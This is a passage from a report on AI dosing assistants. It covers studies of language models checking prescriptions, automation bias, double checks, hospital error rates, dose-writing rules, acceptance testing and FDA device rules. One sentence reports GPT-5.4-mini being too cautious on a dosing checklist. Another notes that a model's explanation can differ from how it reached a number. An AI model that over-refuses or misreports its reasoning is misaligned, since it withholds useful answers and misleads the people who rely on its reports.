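(Gemini's published counts do not add up. The 10% is the figure that fits its published accuracy.)

Ong's study had only six pharmacists, so the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.38 across the three arrangements). The pharmacists found 66% of the errors that could cause serious harm when Claude helped them, compared with 52% for Claude alone.

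The two pharmacist studies found opposite results for dosing errors. In Ong's study, pharmacists alone found 52% of them and pharmacists with Claude found 43%. In Liu's study, pharmacists alone found 5 of 11 and pharmacists with Qwen3-14B found all 11. Ong's group points out that Claude learned from a broad mix of text, not just from curated drug information and the latest dosing guidelines. The most likely reason for the difference is that Qwen3-14B was given the dosing section of the package insert, though the cases in Liu's study were also much simpler.

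Liu and colleagues tested the effect of the inserts directly. Without them, the model made false statements about 42 of the 213 prescriptions, 19 of which involved wrong dosing advice. With them, it made false statements about 10, eight of which involved drug interactions. In Ong's study, however, reference text did not improve Claude's accuracy, which went from 51% to 49%. Ong's group considers irrelevant retrieved text a possible cause. Liu's system was unlikely to retrieve the wrong passage because it looked up each insert by the drug's code.

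Liu's data included only eleven dosing errors and did not include patients' weight or kidney function. The model could compare a dose with the printed range for the patient's age, but it could not have checked a dose in mg/kg. False alarms would also make up a larger share of alerts where errors are rarer. In this sample, 29% of prescriptions contained an error, and about 80% of the model's alerts were genuine. Liu and colleagues estimate that 35% would be genuine if only 5% of prescriptions contained an error.

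Abu-Farha's cases included 12 wrong doses and 8 wrong frequencies, but the paper does not report how many of each the chatbots found. Overall accuracy ranged from 73.3% to 86.7% across English and Arabic. When the cases were split by specialty, with 15 in each, accuracy ranged from 53.3% to 93.3%. Both extremes came from GPT-5, which got 8 of 15 respiratory cases right in Arabic and 14 of 15 neurology cases right in English.

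*Human-Level and Beyond* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 models with 27 licensed pharmacists on 100 questions about prescription errors from the RxBench test. On single-choice questions, Grok-4 got 94.1% right, while the pharmacists averaged 83.3% to 90.2% across three ranks. Both models and pharmacists did much worse on short-answer questions, which are closer to real review. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.49 on a measure that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms (1 is perfect), compared with 0.24 to 0.32 for the pharmacists.

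The pharmacists took a closed-book exam, although at work they can look up a dose. The most striking gap, 80% for the best model against 20–23% for the pharmacists, comes from only ten questions, each with several right options. The pharmacists usually found most of the right options, but missing one made the whole answer wrong. Dosing is one of the 14 error types in RxBench, but the paper's text doesn't give a separate score for it.

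### Whether a second model is independent

Models from different companies could still make the same mistakes, since they learn from much of the same text. Yang and colleagues infer "shared error tendencies" among the best models because the models' scores did not differ significantly. That inference is weak, because two models can have equal scores and fail on different questions.

The children's cases offer better evidence. All four chatbots were right in both languages on 23 of the 60 cases. If the four had erred independently of one another, that would have happened on only about 12, even allowing for how often each agreed with itself across the two languages. Their errors therefore clustered on the same cases, so a second chatbot would catch fewer of the first one's mistakes than its own accuracy suggests. (Copilot had moved to GPT-5 by the time of the test, so those two may not have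 been separate models at all.)

A program that recalculates the dose avoids this problem for the arithmetic. But if it receives the wrong patient weight, it will use that weight unless something first checks it against the patient's record. Zhao and colleagues' system checked its inputs this way.

### When two nurses check a dose

Many hospitals require an independent double check for high-risk medicines, in which a second person works out the dose without seeing the first person's answer. The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) covered 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that double checks reduce errors or harm.

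The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US safety organisation, disagreed. ISMP's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* points out that all seven studies that compared error rates found fewer errors with double checks, and that many were too small to give a clear result. ISMP recommends double checks only for a few high-risk drugs and tasks, which most of the studies did not test.

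Both sides agree that good studies are rare, and observations on hospital wards partly explain the dispute. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of them, but only 36 of those checks (1%) were independent. Nearly all the others were "primed", meaning one nurse had shared information that could influence the other.

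Macquarie University's *Errors in administration of medicine* reports that when this hospital's rules required a double check, the raw error rates were 72 per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 single-checked doses. When double checks were optional, the odds of an error were 29% lower if nurses chose to do one. The check itself may have prevented errors, or the nurses who chose to do it may have been more careful anyway.

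A randomised simulation trial, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), avoids that problem. Pairs of nurses from two children's hospitals prepared medicines with planted errors. They found 66.3% of errors with single checks and 77.7% with independent double checks, which took about five minutes longer per set of medicines. If each nurse had missed 33.7% of errors independently of the other, the pair would have missed 11.4% (0.337 × 0.337) and found 88.6%.

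Part of that shortfall probably comes from errors that are hard for everyone to catch. The trial also found social loafing, meaning that people make less effort when they work in pairs. Experienced nurses improved from 63.2% to 82.5% with a double check. Nurses with less than five years' experience fell from 73.0% to 67.0%, though that difference could be due to chance. These less experienced nurses found 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers.

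Weight-based doses seem especially hard to check. ISMP's *Independent Double Checks* cites studies in which double checks caught up to 95% of errors. It also cites a 2018 simulation in which double checks caught only 33% of weight-based dosing errors and single checks caught 9%, although all the double-checkers caught a wrong vial. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors were already present when the nurses double-checked, and all of them reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses had discussed the step that was wrong.

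ISMP explains that a second person rarely repeats a random slip in arithmetic, but a confusing label or badly presented information can mislead both people, like the shared formula in the calculation above. If a chart wrongly lists a patient's weight as 22 kg, two nurses who separately calculate the dose from it will both get 330 mg.

### When clinicians see the AI's answer first

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. A person who sees the AI's dose before calculating their own is not checking it independently. The size of the resulting bias varies greatly between experiments.

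*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward. Each doctor chose doses of fluid and a blood pressure drug, then saw a recommendation that the researchers had written but presented as an AI's. The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% if the cases where they asked for senior help are included. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe ones.

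These figures are probably close to a best case. The doctors had already committed to a dose, had no time pressure, and knew that nobody had tested the system prospectively on patients. The unsafe doses were extreme, as Festor and colleagues acknowledge, so the doctors might more often have accepted a dose that was 2.2 times too high. Eye tracking showed that the doctors looked longer at unsafe recommendations but did not return to the patient's chart or monitor any more than after safe ones.

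In Liu's study, the pharmacists saw the model's alerts during their review. They accepted 5 of its 15 false alarms and dismissed one genuine alert. They were free to add other problems, but the totals show that they questioned none of the prescriptions the model had passed. Their review time fell from 2.33 to 1.12 minutes per prescription, which suggests that they mostly worked through the model's list. Relying on the list did no harm because the model had found all 62 faulty prescriptions. The study therefore can't show whether the pharmacists would have noticed an error that the model missed.

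Outside medication, the effect can be much larger. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The review reports that wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

The evidence is mixed on whether clinicians should make their own decision before seeing the AI's advice. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) describes one experiment in which doctors diagnosed more accurately when the advice came after their own decision, and another in which veterinary radiologists did better when it came first, because they rarely revised a judgement once made. In the paper's own simulation, 50 pharmacists checked whether pills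 matched a prescription. Their trust in the AI dropped most when it wrongly challenged a correct decision, so a checker that raises many false alarms may lose its influence before it catches a real error.

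## What research on human medication errors found

Hospital medication error rates are an obvious baseline for judging an AI system, but they are easy to misuse because published rates range from under 10% of doses to nearly 99%. The range is mostly due to differences in what researchers counted and how they counted it.

### Errors per dose and per order

| Setting | How errors came to light | Counted per | Result |
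|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital inpatients, review | Direct observation | Opportunity for error, timing errors excluded | 10.5% (median) |
| Latin American hospitals, review | Observation | Dose given | 32% (median), or 9.7% without timing errors |
| Newborn intensive care | Direct observation | Dose given | 68.0% |
| Bone marrow transplant wards | Direct observation | Dose given | 98.8% |
| Children in UK hospitals, review | Checks of prescriptions | Opportunity for error, or prescription | 9.8%, 30.5% or 90.9% |
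| Newborn intensive care, review | Several methods | 100 medication orders | 5.5 to 77.9 errors |
| Finnish specialist hospitals | Voluntary reports | Nothing | 1,447 reports in a year |

In direct observation, a researcher watches nurses prepare and give medicines and compares each dose with the order. *Drug Administration Errors in Hospital Inpatients*, a review of studies up to 2011, calculated error rates as a share of "opportunities for error", which are all doses ordered plus all doses given without an order. Its median error rate of 10.5% is probably the best single estimate for ordinary wards.

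Reported error rates depend as much on how a study defines an error as on the ward. In *Drug administration errors in Latin America*, the median error rate fell by more than two-thirds when the reviewers left out doses given at the wrong time, which brought it close to the figure in the broader review. *How to get over with medication errors underestimation?*, the source of the 98.8%, points out that some studies count poor hygiene during preparation as a medication error and others don't. A rate of 98.8% therefore doesn't mean that almost every patient received the wrong amount.

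Prescribing figures have the same problem. *Mapping the prevalence and nature of drug related problems among hospitalised children* reviewed technical prescribing errors, which are faults in how the order is written. In two studies that counted opportunities for error, the median error rate was 9.8%. A third found errors in 76 of 249 prescriptions (30.5%), and a fourth, which judged old prescriptions against the hospital's own standards, found them in 90.9%. None of the four looked at how serious the errors were. Another review, *Medication Errors in Pediatrics*, cites errors in 5–27% of children's medication orders, but that range covers dispensing and administration as well as prescribing.

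Voluntary reports can't provide an error rate, and neither can reports of chatbot errors. They also give a different picture of what goes wrong than observation does. Laatikainen, Sneck and Turpeinen (2020), in *The Risks and Outcomes Resulting From Medication Errors*, analysed Finnish reports about the 15 medicines that came up most often, and 33.9% of those reports concerned a medicine the patient never received. Omissions made up only 2.3% of the errors that observers saw in newborn intensive care. The patients were very different, but omissions are probably also easier to notice than errors that leave no evidence, such as an injection given too fast, because a missed tablet is still in the drawer at the end of the shift.

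The newborn study, *Clinical and economic impact of medication administration errors among neonates*, also counted wrong doses separately. Observers watched nurses give 1,093 doses to 170 babies and recorded 1,288 errors. The most common was giving the drug at the wrong rate (272). Wrong doses accounted for 219, a fifth of the errors when timing errors are excluded. If the same share held on ordinary wards, the median error rate of 10.5% would mean about two wrong doses per 100 opportunities. This estimate is rough because newborn intensive care and adult wards are unlikely to have the same mix of errors. But it is a fairer comparison for an AI system than the full 10.5%, because a chatbot that calculates doses doesn't give them, so it can't miss one or run a drip too fast.

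### Miscalculated and tenfold doses

"Wrong dose" in these counts includes both calculation mistakes and slips with the syringe after a correct calculation. Levin's nine-question online test covered only the calculation, and nurses got about 7% of the answers wrong. That figure isn't an error rate for real doses. Nurses on a ward face more interruptions, but labels, colleagues or a pharmacist may help catch their mistakes.

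Tenfold errors are hard to count by observation because they are rare. If one dose in 2,000 were ten times too high or too low, a team that watched 1,093 doses would have a 58% chance of seeing no such error. Most of what hospitals know about these errors therefore comes from reports.

Pharmacy Times (2004) describes two typical cases. A doctor prescribed the antipsychotic Haldol as "Haldol .5 mg", and the pharmacy dispensed 5 mg because the reader overlooked the decimal point. The patient took several doses. Patients prescribed the blood thinner Coumadin as "Coumadin 1.0 mg" have received 10 mg. Both errors came from how a correct dose was written, not from a miscalculation.

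Babies are more exposed to tenfold errors than adults. *Voluntary Neonatal Medication Incident Reporting* lists several reasons, including tiny doses, dosing by weight and weeks of gestation, and immature kidneys and livers. Babies also can't question an injection that looks different from usual. Packaging adds to the risk. A tenfold overdose for an adult might require ten tablets or vials, which would make most nurses stop, but a newborn who needs 0.1 mL can receive 1 mL from the same vial and syringe.

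### How accurately families measure liquids

At home, someone still has to measure the dose after calculating it. In *Assessment of the Availability and Accuracy of Dosing Devices*, a study from Ghana, oral syringes measured 5 mL most accurately, followed by cups and then spoons. The syringe volumes had a standard deviation of 0.02 mL, compared with 0.35 mL and 0.7 mL in two earlier studies that the paper cites. The paper suggests that caregivers in those studies may not have made full use of their devices.

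If the measured volumes centre on 5 mL and follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 0.35 mL puts 95% of doses between 4.3 and 5.7 mL. With a standard deviation of 0.7 mL, the range is 3.6 to 6.4 mL, and about 15% of doses are more than 20% above or below 5 mL.

A parent can fill a measuring device exactly to the line and still give the wrong amount, because some devices are inaccurate. *Quality of measuring devices enclosed with paediatric oral liquid dosage forms* tested the cups, spoons, droppers and one syringe that came with 44 children's antimicrobial medicines in Sri Lanka. For a target of 2.5 mL, only 12 of the 44 devices were within 10%, and 14 were more than 20% off. The syringe was among those 14, although it was accurate at 5 mL.

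Families don't necessarily choose the most accurate device. *Can use of pictograms reduce liquid medication administration errors by mothers?* found that 39% of 310 mothers in the Indian city of Ujjain preferred the measuring cup, more than any other device, and that the most common reason for choosing a device was ease of use. Volunteers in *Dosing Accuracy of Oral Extemporaneous Suspensions of Antibiotics* preferred a double-ended measuring spoon to an oral syringe, although the spoon gave larger errors at both 2.5 and 5 mL.

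All these figures come from measuring exercises and device tests, so they don't measure what share of parents get a dose wrong at home. But they show why rounding 4.6875 mL to 4.7 mL makes no difference to a child whose parent may pour anything from 4 to 5.5 mL.

### Grading errors by harm

The US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP) introduced an index of medication errors in 1996 and revised it in 2022. The index grades errors by whether they reached the patient and, if so, how much harm they did. The table applies the nine categories of the NCC MERP (2022) index to one invented mistake, in which a doctor orders "4U" of insulin and a nurse reads it as 40 units.

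| Category | Meaning | What happens with the insulin |
|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances that could cause an error | The order says "4U", but the nurse reads it correctly |
| B | Error that did not reach the patient | A pharmacist notices the 40 before anyone gives it |
| C | Reached the patient, no harm | The patient gets 40 units and is fine |
| D | Reached the patient, who needed monitoring or treatment to rule out or prevent harm | Nurses check the patient's glucose every hour |
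| E | Temporary harm that needed treatment | Low glucose causes confusion until the patient gets sugar |
| F | Temporary harm that led to a hospital stay or a longer one | The patient stays two extra days |
| G | Permanent harm | The patient has lasting brain damage |
| H | The patient needed treatment to stay alive | Staff have to resuscitate the patient |
| I | May have contributed to death | The patient dies |

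The same misreading can fall anywhere from category B to category I, depending on who noticed it, how soon, and how well the patient tolerated the dose. A test of a language model measures only the mistake. No patient takes the dose, so a wrong answer resembles category A or B at most. In actual use, its category would depend on people and checks that the test leaves out.

Counts of errors and counts of possible harm can differ widely. *Voluntary Neonatal Medication Incident Reporting* cites a study of two US hospitals that recorded 91 errors per 100 admissions among newborns in intensive care and 50 among newborns on other wards. The study also counted potential adverse drug events, which are errors that could have injured the baby, and found 46 per 100 admissions in intensive care and 9 on other wards. Intensive care had less than twice the error rate of the other wards but about five times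 the rate of potential adverse drug events.

### Rules for writing doses and units

Many reported errors were traced to a number or unit written in a misleading way. ISMP collects these reports and publishes the patterns in its *List of Error-Prone Abbreviations* (2024), which applies to screens and printed labels as well as handwriting. The table gives the entries most relevant to dosing and the rules on weights and household measures, with the size of the error each can prevent.

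| Rule | Misreading it prevents | Size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Record weight in kilograms only | 22 lb as 22 kg | 2.2 times |
| Measure oral liquids in mL only | Teaspoon as tablespoon | 3 times |
| No zero after the decimal point | 1.0 mg as 10 mg | 10 times |
| A zero before the decimal point | .5 mg as 5 mg | 10 times |
| Write "units" in full | 4U as 40, or 4u as 44 | 10 or 11 times |
| Leave a space between number and unit | 10mg with the "m" read as one or two zeros | 10 to 100 times |
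| Write "mcg" for micrograms | µg as mg | 1,000 times |
| Leave a space between drug and dose | "propranolol20 mg" as 120 mg | 6 times |
| Use commas or words in large numbers | 100000 as 1,000,000 | 10 times |
| Give the strength as an amount per volume | Adrenaline 1:10,000 confused with 1:1,000 | 10 times |

Two of these rules have limits. A laboratory may need to report a creatinine of 1.0 to show how precise the measurement is, so software that removes every trailing zero would lose that information. The rule on commas works only in countries that use them to separate thousands, such as the United States. Elsewhere a comma can be the decimal point, as ISMP warns in a note to the rule, so a reader in Germany could take "1,500 mg" to mean one and a half milligrams.

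The rule on kilograms would have protected the 22 lb child. Under ISMP's hospital guidance (ISMP, 2024), staff should lock scales so that they can't display pounds, which prevents unit errors. They should also weigh each patient at admission, which prevents input errors from relying on a stated, estimated or earlier weight. NCC MERP gives similar advice and adds that staff should weigh newborns and cancer patients more often, since their weight can change quickly.

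Many hospitals have been slow to adopt the rule. According to a draft statement by the Emergency Nurses Association (ENA, 2025), the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, recommended weighing children in kilograms in 2008 but did not require it. ISMP made metric weights one of its best practices in 2014. In a 2022 ISMP survey cited in the draft, fewer than 60% of hospitals recorded adults' weights in kilograms only. The association has since published its final position, set out in *Weighing all patients in kilograms* (Stone, 2026).

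Becker's Hospital Review's *National alert* describes a nurse who gave a hospital patient a fatal overdose of morphine after confusing fluid drams with millilitres on a plastic dosing cup. A fluid dram is an old pharmacy unit of about 3.7 mL, so filling the cup to 5 drams instead of 5 mL gives about 18.5 mL. A cup marked only in millilitres has no dram scale to misread. ISMP has received more than 50 reports of mix-ups between millilitres and household measures such as drops and teaspoons, some of which put patients in hospital.

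The Joint Commission used to enforce several of these rules directly through its "Do Not Use" list, created in 2004 (*Facts About the “Do Not Use” List/Prohibited Abbreviations*). The list banned "U", "IU", trailing zeros and missing leading zeros, among other things, from all medication orders. From January 2026 it is no longer a separate requirement for hospitals, though they must still standardise their abbreviations, symbols and dose designations. Joint Commission's *Prepublication Standards* (2025) mark the requirement as deleted, explaining that more direct requirements replace it or that it has moved into guidance for inspections. ISMP's 2024 list still describes the old requirement as binding, so a developer who relies on it alone will get the legal position wrong. The safety advice still applies because ".5 mg" is still easy to misread.

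The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), in force since January 2026, still explicitly require hospitals to standardize concentrations by limiting the number of strengths in which they stock each drug. To give 1 mg of adrenaline, a nurse needs 1 mL of the 1 mg/mL solution but 10 mL of the 0.1 mg/mL solution. If a ward stocks only one of them, the nurse can't apply the volume for one to the other. For blood thinners, hospitals must also use single-dose packs, prefilled syringes or premixed bags where these exist, which leaves much less to measure at the bedside.

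### Ranking safeguards by how much they rely on people

Safety specialists rank safeguards by how much each one depends on someone remembering, noticing or choosing the right thing.

| Strength | Kind of safeguard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | The design makes the error physically impossible or nearly so | An oral syringe whose tip doesn't fit an intravenous line |
| | Software refuses to continue | No daily methotrexate order without a cancer diagnosis |
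| | Standard products and default settings | One strength of each drug, or a weekly default for methotrexate |
| | Checks and reminders | Double checks and on-screen warnings |
| Weakest | Policies and training | A memo that tells staff to record kilograms |

The clearest support for the top of the table comes from vincristine, a cancer drug that doctors inject into a vein. Injected into the spinal fluid, it destroys the nervous system and usually kills. ISMP knows of more than 130 cases in which this happened, when staff picked up a syringe of vincristine instead of another drug meant for the spine. Its solution is to dilute vincristine in a small bag that holds 25 mL for a child or 50 mL for an adult, which is too much liquid to inject into the spine. Decades of written warnings had not stopped the deaths, but ISMP has no report of the error with vincristine in a bag. Reporting is voluntary,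 so the error may still have happened.

Safeguards against methotrexate dosing errors use the next levels. Patients with rheumatoid arthritis take the drug once a week, but a doctor who is used to daily medicines may order it daily, which is seven times too much. ISMP asks hospitals to set their software to "weekly" by default and to block a daily order unless the doctor confirms a suitable cancer diagnosis. The American Pharmacists Association describes guidance for community pharmacies in which the cash register can block the sale until a pharmacist steps in.

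Label wording also caused some of the deaths. Labels once allowed patients to split the weekly dose into three parts, taken 12 hours apart. Some patients kept taking 2.5 mg every 12 hours for several days instead of stopping after the third tablet. Over a full week, that would be 35 mg instead of 7.5 mg. In 2020 the FDA removed the option from the label, which was a stronger fix than clearer instructions.

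ISMP's *Survey Shows Room for Improvement with Three New Best Practices for Hospitals* (2026), which had 93 respondents, includes staff accounts of the limits of weaker safeguards. One barrier they named was that a policy doesn't stop nurses from leaving a syringe unattended halfway through an injection. They said that watching how people work and changing the workflow to make the right action easy helped most often. The respondents chose to take part and were judging their own hospitals, so the survey's percentages may well make those hospitals look better than they are.

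ISMP also bases its priorities on error reports and the judgement of an expert panel, and few of its best practices are supported by a trial. The 2026–2027 edition has 15 best practices, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *15 hospital best practices for medication safety*. ISMP's *Targeted Medication Safety Best Practices for Hospitals* still addresses problems with weights and liquid measures.

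### Prescribing software, pumps and barcodes

Computerised prescribing removes illegible handwriting and can block an order outright, as with methotrexate, but it doesn't remove unit errors by itself. ISMP's consultants often find digital scales that let staff switch between pounds and kilograms, and some record systems accept a weight in either. If someone selects the wrong unit on a screen, the software will use the wrong weight for every dose it calculates.

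Warnings have a different weakness, which is that a doctor who has dismissed dozens of pointless alerts may dismiss the next one without reading it. The override rate of up to 95% that Ong's group cited doesn't show that doctors were wrong to dismiss the alerts, since overriding 95 of 100 alerts is sensible if those 95 are pointless. The methotrexate block avoids this weakness because it concerns one drug and one well-known mistake, so staff rarely see it without good reason.

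Infusion pumps can check the rate a nurse enters against limits set for each drug and type of ward. If the order is 1.5 mg/kg per hour and the nurse types 15, the pump warns of an overdose. A single larger dose at the start of an infusion needs its own limit, since a rate that is safe for a few minutes could be lethal over hours. The limits work only if the nurse selects the drug from the pump's library. ISMP wants hospitals to use them for more than 95% of infusions, so a hospital that just meets the target could still run almost one infusion in 20 without any limit.

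ISMP also recommends connecting the pump to the patient's record, so that the ordered rate appears on the pump and the nurse only has to confirm it. This prevents typing errors. But a wrong order also reaches the pump unchanged, and a nurse who no longer enters the number has one less chance to question it.

Some injections have to go in so slowly that a nurse can't reasonably push them by hand. In ISMP's survey, 58% of respondents said their hospital always used a pump with dose limits for these, and 18% said it never did. The reasons for not using one were mostly practical, such as too few pumps and too little space.

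Barcode scanning checks that the patient and the product match the order. It would stop a nurse from giving a 5 mg tablet when the order is for 0.5 mg. But if someone entered ".5 mg" into the system as 5 mg, the scanner would confirm the 5 mg tablet as correct. Scanning can therefore catch errors made after the order is entered, but not errors in the order itself, where wrong calculations are usually found.

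The survey also describes errors that scanning itself makes possible:

- Some staff take the scanner's beep to mean that the medicine is right, when it only means that the scanner has read the code.
- Some scan a "proxy", such as a picture of the barcode from the internet, instead of the product in their hand. Only 53% of respondents said their hospital had fully acted to prevent this.
- A bag that the pharmacy has mixed may still carry the barcode of the plain fluid inside, and a nurse who scans that code hasn't checked the drug. In 57% of hospitals, the pharmacy label always covers it.
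- When a code won't scan, nurses often choose the first reason on the list, "scanner broken", so the hospital never learns which barcodes are faulty.

The survey measured how fully hospitals had adopted these practices, so it can't show how many errors the scanners prevented. It does give a reason to distrust the share of doses scanned as a common measure of success, because a hospital can report that staff scanned nearly every dose even if some scans were of a picture or the wrong label.

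Error counts can mislead in the same way. ISMP advises hospitals not to treat their error rate as a sign of safe practice, and 70% of respondents said their hospital fully followed this advice. If a hospital persuades its nurses to report near misses, its recorded errors rise even as its wards become safer, while a hospital where everyone is afraid to report can look almost free of errors.

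## Conditions for deployment and oversight

Hospitals have made several safeguards against human medication errors mandatory, such as using scales that can't display pounds. No regulator seems to have published a similar list of safeguards for AI assistants that calculate doses. A developer can still assemble one from hospital guidance, the experiments with calculators and checks, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which describes what clinicians should be able to see before they act on a program's advice.

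### Requirements for a dosing assistant

In the table, "inference" means that the evidence supports a requirement but no rule or standard applies it to AI assistants.

| Requirement | Existing rule or standard | Status for an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A unit with every number, and liquids in mL | ISMP's rules for writing doses | Voluntary standard that already covers screens |
| Weight confirmed in kilograms | ISMP and emergency nurses' guidance | Standard in hospitals, inference at home |
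| A validated calculator for every sum | None | Inference |
| Formula and inputs on display | FDA guidance, not binding | Recommended for clinicians' software, inference for patients |
| Hard dose limits | ISMP's practices for pumps and methotrexate | Inference |
| A question when a value is missing | FDA guidance recommends flagging missing values | Flagging recommended for clinicians' software, asking is an inference |
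| Referral for high-risk medicines | A term of Utah's pilot | Inference elsewhere |

If the parent of the feverish one-year-old types only "22", the assistant should ask whether that means pounds or kilograms. It should also ask the child's age, so that an age-based limit can catch a misread weight. The answer should then show the weight (22 lb, or 10 kg), the rule (15 mg/kg), the strength of the liquid, the dose in milligrams and the volume (4.7 mL).

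The displayed calculation steps have to come from the calculator's record, because a model's explanation can differ from how it reached the number. Anthropic's researchers saw this when they traced how a model added two numbers.

When a dose exceeds a hard limit, the assistant should withhold the number. If it shows 1,500 mg with a warning beside it, a tired parent may read only the dose.

Before calculating a child's paracetamol dose, the assistant needs to ask for the child's weight and its unit, the child's age, the strength of the liquid, the time of the last dose, the total given in the past 24 hours and any other medicine that contains paracetamol. Faced with this many questions, some parents will give up and guess. A short form may work better than a conversation, and the assistant can skip any question whose answer could not change the dose.

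### A worked acceptance test

Suppose a hospital will accept an assistant only if testing shows, with 95% confidence, that its error rate is below 1 in 1,000. The assistant then has to answer about 3,000 independent cases without a mistake, by the formula for error-free trials. The hospital can allow some errors if it tests more cases.

| Errors allowed | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,750 |
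| 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7,760 |

The hospital has to choose a row before it starts. Otherwise the developer could keep adding cases after each failure until the assistant passed.

The larger tests are less likely to fail a good assistant. An assistant with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000 would fail the 3,000-case test about a quarter of the time, but the 7,760-case test less than 1% of the time. An assistant with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of passing either test.

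The cases also have to be independent. If 3,000 cases consist of 300 drugs with ten patients each, and the assistant has the wrong rule for one drug, it may fail all ten of that drug's cases together. The effective number of cases is

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where n is the number of cases, m is the number per drug, and r measures how strongly errors cluster by drug, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If r is 1, the 3,000 cases are worth only 300, and a perfect score shows only that the error rate is below 1%. If r is 0.1, they are worth about 1,580, and the limit is 0.19%. Testing more drugs with fewer patients each reduces the problem.

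Preparing the reference answers would take the most work in a test of 3,000 cases. If 1% of them were wrong, a perfect assistant would appear to make 30 errors. Two pharmacists working independently, each spending five minutes per case, would need 500 hours in total.

### Weighting errors by severity

An assistant that passes testing can still do harm. At a million dosing answers a year, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 means 1,000 wrong answers. Many might be off by a few milligrams, but some could be off by a factor of ten, so a hospital needs to treat severe errors differently from minor ones.

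Separate limits for serious and minor errors prevent an assistant from offsetting more serious errors with fewer minor ones. A weighted total would allow this. If a serious error counted as much as 100 minor ones, for example, an assistant could make one more serious error and keep the same score by making 100 fewer minor ones. The limits below are illustrative.

| Kind of error | Limit | Error-free cases needed | Errors still allowed per million answers |
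|---|---|---|---|
| Any clinically relevant error | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Error that could cause serious harm | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100 |
| Tenfold error | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 |

Writing 300,000 test cases by hand is impractical, but developers can reduce the number needed by having an ordinary program do the calculation. They can then test every input the program accepts. For example, weights from 3.0 to 80.0 kg in steps of 0.1 kg, combined with three strengths of a liquid, make 2,313 combinations, which a computer can check in seconds. Only the language model's part, such as reading the question and choosing the calculator, then needs a statistical test.

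A range check also helps. Suppose the model makes no tenfold errors in 3,000 cases, so its error rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. The developer then plants 300 tenfold errors and the range check stops them all, so it probably misses fewer than 1 in 100. Together, these results put the rate of tenfold errors that reach a user below 1 in 100,000, using only 3,300 cases. Confidence in this combined figure is about 90%, lower than for either estimate alone, because either could be wrong. The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones, because a check that stops 1,500 mg for a toddler may pass 900 mg for a baby.

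The test also needs a minimum share of useful answers, so that an assistant can't pass by being too cautious, as GPT-5.4-mini was with the DoseBench checklist.

### Testing again after each update

A test result applies only to the version of the model that was tested. A company can replace the model behind an assistant without changing the hospital's screens, and the assistant may then be better at arithmetic but ask fewer questions.

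Rerunning the test takes little effort once the reference answers exist, but after a developer fixes the errors it exposed, a second run on the same cases shows little about other drugs or patients. New cases avoid this problem, but a company that submits enough versions may still pass by luck. If 14 versions all have a true error rate of 1 in 1,000, and each has about a 5% chance of passing a new test, there is about an even chance that at least one passes. A hospital should therefore ask how many versions failed before one passed.

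Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the FDA has asked how device makers could detect and respond to changes in another company's model. The agency mentioned contracts and technical controls. For a dosing assistant, a contract could require notice of each update and access to the old version until the new one has passed testing.

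### When the FDA treats dosing software as a device

In the United States, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. The FDA can infer that intention from labels, advertising and the maker's statements. Its policy on software functions gives the example of an app that controls a light. The app is not a device if the maker sells it for general lighting, but it becomes one if the maker promotes it to doctors for examining patients.

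Since 2016 the law has exempted some decision-support software. To qualify, a program must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

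A single dose, such as 150 mg, does not fit easily under the third criterion, which the FDA interprets as covering lists of options but not a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". Under the January 2026 guidance, however, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This is enforcement discretion, so the software remains a device and the agency could change its policy.

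| Software | User | FDA's position |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on using a drug for a disease, consistent with its approved label | Clinician | Not a device, if the clinician can review the basis |
| Recommendation of one specific antibiotic | Clinician | Not enforced, if only one option is appropriate |
| Simple routine calculation, such as body mass index | Clinician | Not enforced |
| Risk of future heart disease | Clinician | Not enforced, if a single score is appropriate |
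| Risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Clinician | Device |
| Dosage plan for radiation therapy | Clinician | Device |
| Reminder to take doses on a preset schedule | Patient | Not enforced |
| Insulin dose for a meal | Patient | Device |

The FDA states that software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, so the exemption does not cover it. The FDA's insulin example also fails the fourth criterion, because a person about to eat has little time to review the calculation.

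The same dose calculation can have a different legal status depending on who uses it and when. An app marketed to tell parents how much paracetamol to give would be a medical device. If a nurse on an ordinary ward used a similar program, the FDA would probably not enforce the device rules. If the nurse used it for adrenaline during a resuscitation, it would probably be treated as a device, because the nurse would have no time to check the result. None of the FDA's examples covers a weight-based dose for a clinician, so the two conclusions about nurses are inferences.

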